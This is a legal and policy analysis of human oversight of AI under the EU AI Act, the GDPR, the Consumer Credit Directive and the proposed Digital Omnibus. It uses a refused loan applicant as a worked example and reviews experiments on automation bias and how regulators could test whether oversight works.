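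That argument is a better reason to leave out details than to leave out a definition. Recruiters and border guards need different rules on how often to check a system, but one general definition of human oversight can cover both. Ho-Dac and Martinez wrote one largely from the Act's own wording. Sterz and colleagues define it in a single sentence as supervision of the system by at least one natural person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects.

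The legislature could have included more detailed rules, as it did with the two-person check, a precise rule for one technology in a law that covers all sectors. Ho-Dac and Martinez would have liked human verification by default wherever a high-risk use threatens someone's physical or mental integrity. Griesel and Matschak likewise regret that the Act has no rules on the frequency or scope of human involvement in particular sectors. The Commission may still offer advice, though it will not be binding, in the guidelines it plans on the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

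General wording helps when technology changes. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, were not yet common products in 2021, but Article 14 covers them if they are high-risk. It is less certain that anyone can comply. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the abilities in Article 14(4) presuppose a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. By contrast, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) considers oversight planned in advance compatible with Article 14. It suggests that the planning could be the deployer's duty under Article 26, but the Act does not expressly assign it to anyone.

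The second criticism is that Article 14 gives the people affected no right to oversight. If the ranking program places a qualified applicant last and the chain rejects her, the chain must tell her that it used a high-risk system. Article 86 also gives some people a right to an explanation, but neither rule entitles her to have a recruiter reread her application.

The Act probably omits a right to human review because Article 14 follows the model of product safety law, which sets requirements for how manufacturers build a product and has authorities check it. The Act's breadth does not explain the omission, since Article 22 of the GDPR also covers every sector yet gives people a right to human intervention, and the first draft of the AI Convention contained a right to human review. The product safety model has the advantage that a well-designed system also protects applicants who never learn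 that software ranked them. It also suits uses such as running a power grid, where there may be no individual decision to review. But the legislature could have kept the design duty and added a right to review for decisions about individuals. Under the Act, the rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority, which may investigate the program without anyone looking at her application again.

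## Where the AI Act and data protection law overlap: the example of a refused loan

The AI Act does not give a rejected loan applicant a right to human review, but she may have one under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023.

Suppose a bank buys a scoring system from a software company and runs it itself. Marta, who has a fixed-term job, applies for a €12,000 loan to replace her heating. The system gives her 431 points, below the bank's threshold of 450, and the bank refuses. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

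Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the bank cannot argue that the Act has replaced it. The Act's preamble confirms that people keep their rights concerning solely automated decisions.

### How Article 14 and Article 22 differ

| Point | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision that significantly affects a person | A high-risk AI system, even if a person takes the decision |
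| Who has the duty | The controller (the bank) | The provider (the software company); the bank has its own duties under Article 26 |
| Timing | Before the decision, and afterwards if the person asks for a review | During design and for as long as the system is in use |
| Form of oversight | A person takes a real part in the decision or reviews it later | People can understand, monitor, override and stop the system |
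| Remedy for the applicant | Human intervention, a chance to contest the decision, compensation for damage | A complaint to the authority |
| Authority | Data protection authority | Market surveillance authority |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Normally €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |

Because the triggers differ, a bank may have to comply with both articles, one or neither. If the scoring system refuses Marta automatically, both apply. If a loan officer examines her file and then refuses her, only Article 14 applies. A simple program that rejects everyone whose instalments would exceed 40% of income is probably not an AI system, but its refusals still fall under Article 22.

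The AI Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if the provider concludes that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only check an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exemption because people may rely too heavily even on a system that is only meant to support them, and no authority reviews the provider's conclusion in advance. The software company in Marta's case cannot use the exemption because credit scoring profiles people, and a system on the list that does so always counts as high-risk.

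### Whether good oversight takes a decision outside Article 22

Suppose the software company and the bank do everything that Articles 14 and 26 require. The program displays the reasons for each score and warns about automation bias. The bank has trained its loan officers and allows them to disregard the score. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the refusal of Marta's loan may still be a solely automated decision.

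Laux and Ruschemeier rely on *SCHUFA*, in which the Court of Justice looked at the whole process of granting a loan and asked how strongly the score determined the result. The AI Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises its use. If a bank's loan officer has refused every applicant below 450 points for a year, the provider and the bank may both have met their duties under the Act even though the decisions were in effect automated. Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the Act expressly makes only the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the causes include motivation and working conditions. The provider can do little, for example, if the bank expects each officer to process 60 files a day.

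In 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor seemed to take a more favourable view of oversight. They stated in a joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, which Laux and Ruschemeier cite, that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. The bank could build on this, because the person involved needs much the same competence and authority under Article 26 of the AI Act as under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines.

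However, the guidelines also expect that person to consider all the relevant data about the applicant, which Article 14 does not require. The bank could oversee the system by monitoring refusal rates on a dashboard and rereading 50 files a week. If Marta's file is not among the 50, nobody has considered her case and the refusal is solely automated, however well the bank supervises the system. Oversight takes the refusal outside Article 22 only if someone properly examines her file before the bank refuses the loan. The regulators' word "could" is compatible with this, so they may disagree with Laux and Ruschemeier less than it seems.

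It is less clear how far *SCHUFA* applies to a bank that does its own scoring. The Court wanted to close a gap that arose because a credit agency calculated the score and a separate lender refused the loan, whereas Marta's bank does both. A court could therefore treat the score and the refusal as one decision and ask only whether the officer influenced it, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber's staff. If the officer confirms every low score without reading the file, Marta wins under either test. If he studies each file carefully and nearly always agrees with the system, the Amsterdam test favours the bank, while *SCHUFA* could still favour Marta.

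Marta would have trouble proving any of this. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human actually made a decision. The AI Act may eventually help, because deployers will have to keep the system's logs, and data protection authorities may request the documentation that the Act requires. A log showing when the officer opened the file and when he confirmed the refusal would be useful evidence, although the Act does not expressly require the system to record these times.

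### What the applicant loses when a person takes part

Suppose the loan officer spent 15 minutes on Marta's file and agreed with the score because her employment contract ends in March. He did not know that her employer had already promised to extend it. Since he took a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and Marta cannot use it to demand that someone hear her side or reconsider the refusal. On the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR, she also has no right to an explanation of the system's logic. If the refusal had been fully automated, she would have had all these rights.

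The GDPR treats the officer's involvement as a substitute for the applicant's right to object, even though he never spoke to her. She can still ask for a copy of her data and have errors corrected, but the data in her file were accurate when she applied. The bank also has an incentive to have an officer examine each file briefly but genuinely, because this may cost less than answering objections.

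Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It applies if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, whether or not a person was involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank might tell Marta that it normally refuses applicants below 450 points, that her fixed-term contract and two late payments lowered her score, and that the officer found no reason to make an exception.

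She would then know that the contract was the problem, but Article 86 does not oblige the bank to listen when she tells it about the extension. It does not provide for a new decision either. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The AI Act's list of provisions with EU-wide maximum fines does not include Article 86, so the penalty for ignoring a request depends on national law.

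### Human intervention under the Consumer Credit Directive

Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which replaces the EU's 2008 rules on consumer credit, gives Marta more. Article 18 requires lenders to assess thoroughly whether a consumer can repay. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer has a right to human intervention, which consists of:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
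- the opportunity to express a point of view;
- a review of the assessment and of the decision on the loan.

The lender must inform consumers of these rights. If it refuses an application, it must also disclose that it assessed the applicant by automated processing.

The right applies when the assessment "involves" automated processing, whereas Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on it. The bank therefore cannot remove the right by having an officer examine the file. Marta can explain that her employer is extending her contract, and the bank has to reconsider. Article 18 also bars the assessment from using information from social networks or sensitive data, such as health data.

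The directive does not specify who carries out the review, so the officer who refused Marta might reconsider his own decision. The bank may also refuse her again. Article 18 probably does not authorise the bank to refuse loans by automated means alone. It gives consumers safeguards when lenders use automated assessments, but a bank that wants to leave the decision to the system still needs one of the GDPR's exceptions.

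Member states had to adopt national laws by November 2025, and the rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. If Marta's country has not adopted its law in time, she generally cannot rely on the directive against a private bank.

The directive covers consumers who borrow up to €100,000, but not mortgages or business loans. Suppose Marta's brother, a self-employed baker, wants to borrow €12,000 for an oven. The bank uses the same system, and an officer examines his file before refusing. He is not borrowing as a consumer, so he has no right to a review under Article 18, and the officer's involvement rules out Article 22. Article 86 may entitle him to an explanation, but no EU rule obliges the bank to reconsider. For a mortgage, the 2014 Mortgage Credit Directive only requires the lender to tell a refused applicant, where applicable, that it based the decision on automated processing.

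### Who must do what, and from when

In December 2026, Marta's protection comes almost entirely from the GDPR and consumer credit law, because the main duties for high-risk AI systems start later.

| Duty | Who has it | Authority | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a refusal to the machine only under an exception, with safeguards (GDPR, Article 22) | Bank | Data protection authority | Since 25 May 2018 |
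| Explain the logic of an automated decision on request (GDPR, Article 15) | Bank | Data protection authority | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Explain, listen and review on request (Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18) | Bank | Authority chosen by the member state | Due from 20 November 2026, through national law |
| Build a system that people can oversee (AI Act, Article 14) | Software company | Market surveillance authority | From 2 December 2027 |
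| Assign competent overseers and tell applicants about the system (AI Act, Article 26) | Bank | Normally its financial supervisor | From 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (AI Act, Article 27) | Bank | Normally its financial supervisor | From 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the role of the AI system (AI Act, Article 86) | Bank | Normally its financial supervisor | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

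The date from which Article 86 applies is uncertain because the article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, whose main rules the 2026 amendment postponed. Marta could argue that it already applies, since the Act's Annex III lists credit scoring. The bank could reply that the amendment also postponed the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. The bank's argument seems stronger, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

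Even after December 2027, a system that was already on the market may be exempt from most of the Act's requirements until the provider significantly changes its design. The bank could therefore use its current system for years without Article 14 applying to it.

The two laws also divide responsibility differently. The AI Act gives oversight duties to both the software company and the bank. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the two are not ordinarily jointly responsible as controllers under the GDPR, even though these duties could suggest it. Their reason is that a company that only supplies a system has no influence on how the bank processes a particular applicant's data. Marta should therefore address her request to the bank. If she was refused because a poorly designed screen hid the date of her employment contract, the data protection authority can act against the bank, but normally not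 against the company that designed the screen.

Banks also have to comply with banking law. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervision, published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. The EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although banks may need some effort to combine the two sets of rules. In its guidelines on granting loans, the EBA already expects banks to understand and monitor their automated models.

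The AI Act avoids some duplication for banks. A bank that complies with the financial rules on internal governance meets the Act's duty to monitor the system, and can keep the logs as part of the records those rules require. Complying with those rules does not, however, meet the Act's duty to assign competent overseers. The EBA's finding is reassuring about banking law, but it does not resolve the dispute over Article 22, which concerns data protection law.

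When the bank prepares its data protection impact assessment, it must use the information that the software company supplies under the AI Act. If that assessment already covers part of what Article 27 of the Act requires, the bank only has to add the rest.

### Human review in other EU laws

Several other EU laws require human involvement in particular fields. Their wording varies, and most don't depend on whether the software counts as AI.

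| Law | What it requires | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Online platforms decide complaints about content and account restrictions under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means | Users, including those who reported content |
| Copyright Directive (2019), Article 17(9) | A person reviews decisions to block or remove uploaded content after a complaint | People who upload content to large sharing platforms |
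| Terrorist Content Regulation (2021), Article 5 | Platforms that use technical measures against terrorist content need safeguards, especially human oversight and verification | People whose lawful content the filter might remove |
| Directive (EU) 2023/2673 on distance financial contracts | Consumers who deal with an online tool, such as a chatbot, can ask for a human before signing | Customers of online financial services |
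| Platform Work Directive (2024) | People oversee automated management systems and review important decisions | People who work through digital platforms |

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act applies only when a user complains. A video platform may delete a clip automatically, but it may not reject the uploader's complaint solely by automated means. This suits a service that makes millions of decisions a day, most of which nobody contests. It protects people less well if they do not know that they can complain, and small platforms are exempt. The article also does not specify whether qualified staff must read each complaint or may supervise a system that proposes the answers. The words "under the supervision" allow the second reading, although a platform whose staff approve every proposed answer without reading it would have trouble showing that it did not decide solely by automated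 means.

### Guidance on the overlap

The bank has little official guidance on how to combine Article 14 with Article 22. The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how the Act relates to other EU law, and in 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board announced they were preparing joint guidelines on the Act and data protection. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, not how to combine the two articles. The Board and the EDPS wrote their 2021 opinion three years before the final text of the Act and two years before *SCHUFA*.

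The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight is newer and more practical, but it addresses the overlap only indirectly, through its advice to treat a system as autonomous if staff rely heavily on it. The EDPS has no power over a commercial bank, but the bank could sensibly follow this advice and offer every refused applicant the safeguards of Article 22, whether or not an officer had looked at the file. For consumer loans, this would require little more of the bank, because Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive already requires an explanation and a review. Self-employed borrowers like Marta's brother would gain the most.

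Some legal risk would remain. If the refusals are in fact solely automated, the bank needs an exception as well as safeguards, and the exception for contracts applies only if automation is necessary. The Commission wants to relax that condition.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published two proposals to simplify EU digital law, known together as the Digital Omnibus. One amended the AI Act, and the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The other, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), is still under negotiation and would amend the GDPR, including Article 22.

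The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. This would replace the right at the start of Article 22 with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

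The first change may matter less than it seems. "May only" still creates a prohibition with exceptions, which is how the Court of Justice already reads Article 22. The new wording removes the old argument that people must object before the rule protects them. But the word "right" also matters legally. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court interpreted the duty to explain a decision in light of the rights that the explanation helps people to use. If the rule were addressed only to companies, future courts might have less basis for similar reasoning.

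The change to the contract exception would affect Marta directly. The test in the regulators' 2018 guidelines is whether a less intrusive method would work, so a bank that receives 40 applications a day and employs ten loan officers would currently find it hard to show that it needs fully automated decisions. Under the proposal, having those officers would no longer count against the bank. According to the proposed preamble, a company that can choose between several equally effective automated solutions should use the least intrusive one, so the bank would compare automated solutions with each other rather than with a loan officer's decision.

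The Commission argues that the change would increase legal certainty. Companies that support it add that regulators have interpreted Article 22 too broadly, and that a lender should not have to prove that no human could have made the decision. This argument has some force. A human can in principle make almost any loan decision, so a strict test of necessity leaves little of the exception. Applicants would also keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection and justice, said of the wider reform that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

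Critics expect the proposal to lead to more automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that it moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also opposes making automated decisions easier. EDRi's description fits the contract exception better than it fits the opening words of the proposed article. Once a company no longer has to consider whether a human could decide instead, the requirement that an automated decision be "necessary" for the contract excludes very little, and people depend on a review they have to request. Consumer credit law gives borrowers a second safeguard, but tenants and insurance customers often have no equivalent.

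AK Europa also criticises a related change, under which people could use their right of access only for data protection purposes. If Marta asks for an explanation of how the system scored her so that she can challenge the refusal in court, the bank might call her request an abuse. She could reply that, according to the Court of Justice, the right to an explanation exists partly so that people can contest decisions.

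The text has changed repeatedly in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. By 22 June, there was another version in a draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). This version again gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision" based solely on automated processing, and it restates the safeguards and the limits on sensitive data. But its preamble keeps the Commission's main point, that a company may leave a decision to a machine even if a human could also have taken it.

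That compromise keeps the familiar wording but weakens the condition of necessity. It may disappoint supporters of reform too, because a preamble is not binding in itself. Earlier in June, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council was shortening the binding text of the wider reform, expanding the preamble and leaving more to the regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary.

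The governments did not approve the June draft on schedule. Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, a page from a Czech industry association. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), so the wording on Article 22 may have changed again since June. Negotiations with Parliament cannot begin until Parliament settles its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until the two institutions agree and a new law takes effect, Marta's bank must comply with Article 22 as it has stood since 2018.

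## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

A loan officer's review helps an applicant only if the officer notices when the AI's credit score is wrong. The experimental evidence that people can do this is mixed, though lawmakers have generally assumed they can. People who use AI usually make better decisions than people without it, but they often do worse than the AI would have done alone because they overrule it in the wrong cases.

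### Findings up to 2024

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concluded from earlier experiments that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They sometimes rely on algorithms too much and sometimes too little, and training does not reliably help. In a policy brief, Walter (2023) cited an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

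A larger synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

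People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone. The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis describes, found both patterns:

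| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

The joint accuracy equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which people corrected a wrong prediction, minus the share in which they replaced a right one. Overriding the AI lowered accuracy by four percentage points with the hotel reviews and raised it by 17 points with the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

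This is a problem for oversight laws, because organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff. However, Article 14 of the AI Act aims to reduce risks, not to raise average accuracy. A nurse who sometimes overrules a correct alarm may still be worth having if she prevents one fatal error, and an average accuracy score would not show that benefit.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

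The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. These people served as applicants for jobs and loans, and the researchers trained AI models to predict their results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both.

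In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw them from a generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums or repaid more money. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

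Despite this warning, participants followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair models removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic models turned the preference for women into a preference for men and led to discrimination against Italians.

Yet even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. They also overrode the fair models to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow algorithms, rather than automation bias. Still, the AI's weak influence on many decisions was enough to reverse which gender benefited. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight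 alone does not prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The participants were professionals who could earn real money, which makes the study more relevant to law than most. But their task was to pick applicants who would perform well, not to look for discrimination, and they earned more by following a discriminatory model. Real employers may create a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

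### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Other experiments found much stronger reliance on AI. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people without AI advice chose candidates of different racial groups at equal rates, but people advised by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. That figure is the study's maximum, not its average, but it is far above the 55% in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. People's reliance on AI evidently varies too much for a law to correct for it as one fixed tendency.

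Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not show whether the AI increased or reduced the total number of errors, but it suggests that medical training is not enough to protect people from following a wrong recommendation.

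The overall pattern has persisted with newer AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that the problem was fading. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

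The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the findings from two largely separate bodies of research are now broadly consistent.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested AI systems that carry out social science research and concludes that human oversight makes such research reliable. Three experts assessed all 280 runs without knowing which set-up had produced them. The experiment counted it as a success when the lead researcher spotted a design flaw and refused to approve the work. That makes sense where the main danger is publishing a false result, but it would give a perfect record to a reviewer who found fault with every project. The measure is less suited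 to a benefits office, which also harms people when it wrongly stops a payment.

### Flawed systems and blame

Green is concerned that a law demanding oversight that people cannot provide can make it easier to use a bad system. Suppose a welfare office wants to buy fraud-detection software that often flags innocent families. The office could hardly defend the purchase if no human were involved, but if a caseworker confirms each flag, it can say that the software only assists her decision. If she misses the errors, the software stays in use, and she takes the blame for a failure that began with the vendor and the managers who bought the software.

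Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop", whose use they compare to greenwashing. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether there is evidence for it.

The argument applies less to the AI Act than to a law that requires only oversight, because the Act also sets requirements on data, accuracy and risk management for providers of high-risk systems. It remains a serious objection wherever a person's sign-off is the main safeguard. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify in writing any use of an algorithm and to show by experiment that the oversight they propose works.

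Johann Laux adopts that demand and adds to it. He starts from the way democracies constrain officials through elections, courts and the separation of powers instead of simply trusting them. Overseers may also lack competence or have the wrong incentives, so an institution should plan for both. The welfare office could have several people decide difficult cases together, have a separate body check its caseworkers, and change its outside auditors regularly so that they do not come to depend on repeat business. It would publish how well its overseers perform, and families could appeal or sue.

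These remedies address the point about blame by moving part of the responsibility from the caseworker to the institution. It is less certain that they would catch more errors. Laux acknowledges that groups can amplify their members' mistakes and that rotating auditors may reduce expertise. He also doubts that the AI Act's two-person check for biometric identification gains much from combining judgements, because two people are too few, so he suggests adding a third. None of the experiments above tested these arrangements.

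### When overseers helped

Overseers have corrected machines in practice. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an article by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, mentions drivers who intervened when their autonomous car was getting into danger and child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. In both cases, people had information or experience of their own to compare with the machine's output, unlike a clerk who sees only a score.

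Feedback on which answers were right may also help people work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session and received no such feedback. Only ten papers included conditions that provided it. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the human–AI combination scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. When they received both, it scored 0.30 above, a difference within the margin of error.

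Berger and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, because no study varied only the feedback. Practice alone does not seem to be enough. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. Feedback is also hard to arrange in some jobs. A bank, for example, learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have.

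Another approach is to involve people only where they improve the result. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with a probability chosen in advance. The system decides alone when the set has one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. For certain tasks, this improves accuracy. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work. However, letting a system decide the easy cases alone can trigger Article 22 of the GDPR, so the more accurate arrangement may be harder to justify legally.

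### How a regulator could test oversight

ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, has published a criticism that most oversight rules focus on an algorithm's predictions in isolation, even where a human makes the final decision. To know whether oversight is effective, a regulator has to examine what the person and the system do together.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two methods. In the first, an inspector uses a checklist to ask whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseers have been trained and told about automation bias. This takes few resources, but a company could pass even if its overseers never catch an error. In the second, overseers work with the system for a set time, and the inspector counts how often they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

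Organisations can collect some of this evidence during normal work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software development, proposes planting errors, as does the EDPS checklist. It also proposes comparing review times with the time a competent person needs, and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Another of its checks compares how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong, since someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not really reviewing it.

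Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 benefit decisions. Overseers in one office catch 60 of the errors but overturn 20 correct decisions, which leaves 60 wrong decisions. Overseers in a second office catch 80 but overturn 150 correct decisions, which leaves 170, more than if nobody had intervened. The second office's results might still be preferable if the software's errors leave families without food and the overseers' errors only delay a payment. A regulator therefore cannot set a threshold without deciding which mistakes matter more. For discrimination, there may be no agreed right answer, because definitions of fairness conflict.

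Small tests are also unreliable. If an overseer must catch eight of ten planted errors to pass, one who normally catches 60% has about a one in six chance of passing, and one who normally catches 80% fails about a third of the time. Larger tests cost more, require people who can design experiments, and may need repeating when the software or staff change. Results from one workplace may not hold in another. But without clear standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and small companies would not know what to do. A European standard on oversight is still in draft.

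*How to Test for Compliance* suggests combining checklists with experiments, using an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. It would make more sense to decide based on risk, since a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. A national benefits agency could reasonably be required to test its overseers before using a system, while a small firm could rely on its provider's tests and plant a few errors of its own to see whether its overseers catch them.

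AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To make them equally reliable, people had to review 39.2% of cases with one and 29.6% with the other, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

### Which legal demands the evidence supports

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, the overseer can find them and the available interventions work. Several legal requirements address these conditions, and experiments support some of these requirements more strongly than others.

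Training is well supported if overseers practise on realistic cases and find out when they were wrong, but a general course on how AI works has much less support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the practice include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

Overseers need the authority to override an AI system, but that authority does not ensure good decisions. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, yet the human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Overseers must also be able to use their authority in practice. A caseworker will hesitate to override the software if each override makes her miss her daily target.

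The support for giving overseers enough time is mostly indirect, because the main experiments here did not vary it. But reviewers cannot compare a recommendation with the file if they have no time to open it. Better interfaces help if they show people something they can check, such as the system's accuracy in similar cases, while explanations alone have had mixed results.

The evidence does not support relying on a person's mere presence. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that a warning about bias is also a weak safeguard. Participants were warned about the AI's bias, not their own tendency to trust it, so the experiment did not directly test the awareness that Article 14(4) of the AI Act calls for. It does show that people can know about a risk and still not act on it.

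## Technical standards for human oversight, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act leaves it to harmonised standards to specify details such as how fast the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to react and how a provider should test for automation bias. The standard on human oversight is still a draft.

### The request and the committee

The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) included human oversight among the requirements that standards should cover. In May 2023, about a year before the AI Act was adopted, the Commission addressed the formal request, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The request lists human oversight as item 5. In 2025 the Commission replaced it with a version based on the final Act.

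According to Ho-Dac and Martinez, the 2023 request called for oversight measures specific to certain systems where their intended purpose justifies them. It also asked the drafters to account for how the Act's requirements depend on each other. For example, oversight depends on transparency.

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In February 2026 the European Commission described its role in the committee in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

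The work fell far behind schedule. On 30 September 2025, the board that supervises the two organisations' programme paused new AI projects unless they served the Commission's request. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, reported this in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). JTC 21 also received a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The delay was one reason the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties.

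### From draft to presumption of conformity

A finished draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone from a country whose standards body belongs to CEN or CENELEC can comment, even if they are not a member of that body. This includes people in the United Kingdom, whose standards body stayed in both organisations after the country left the EU. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.

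Next, the Commission assesses the standard. For the AI Act, it relies on its own staff instead of outside consultants and uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with EU law without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably, and should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources.

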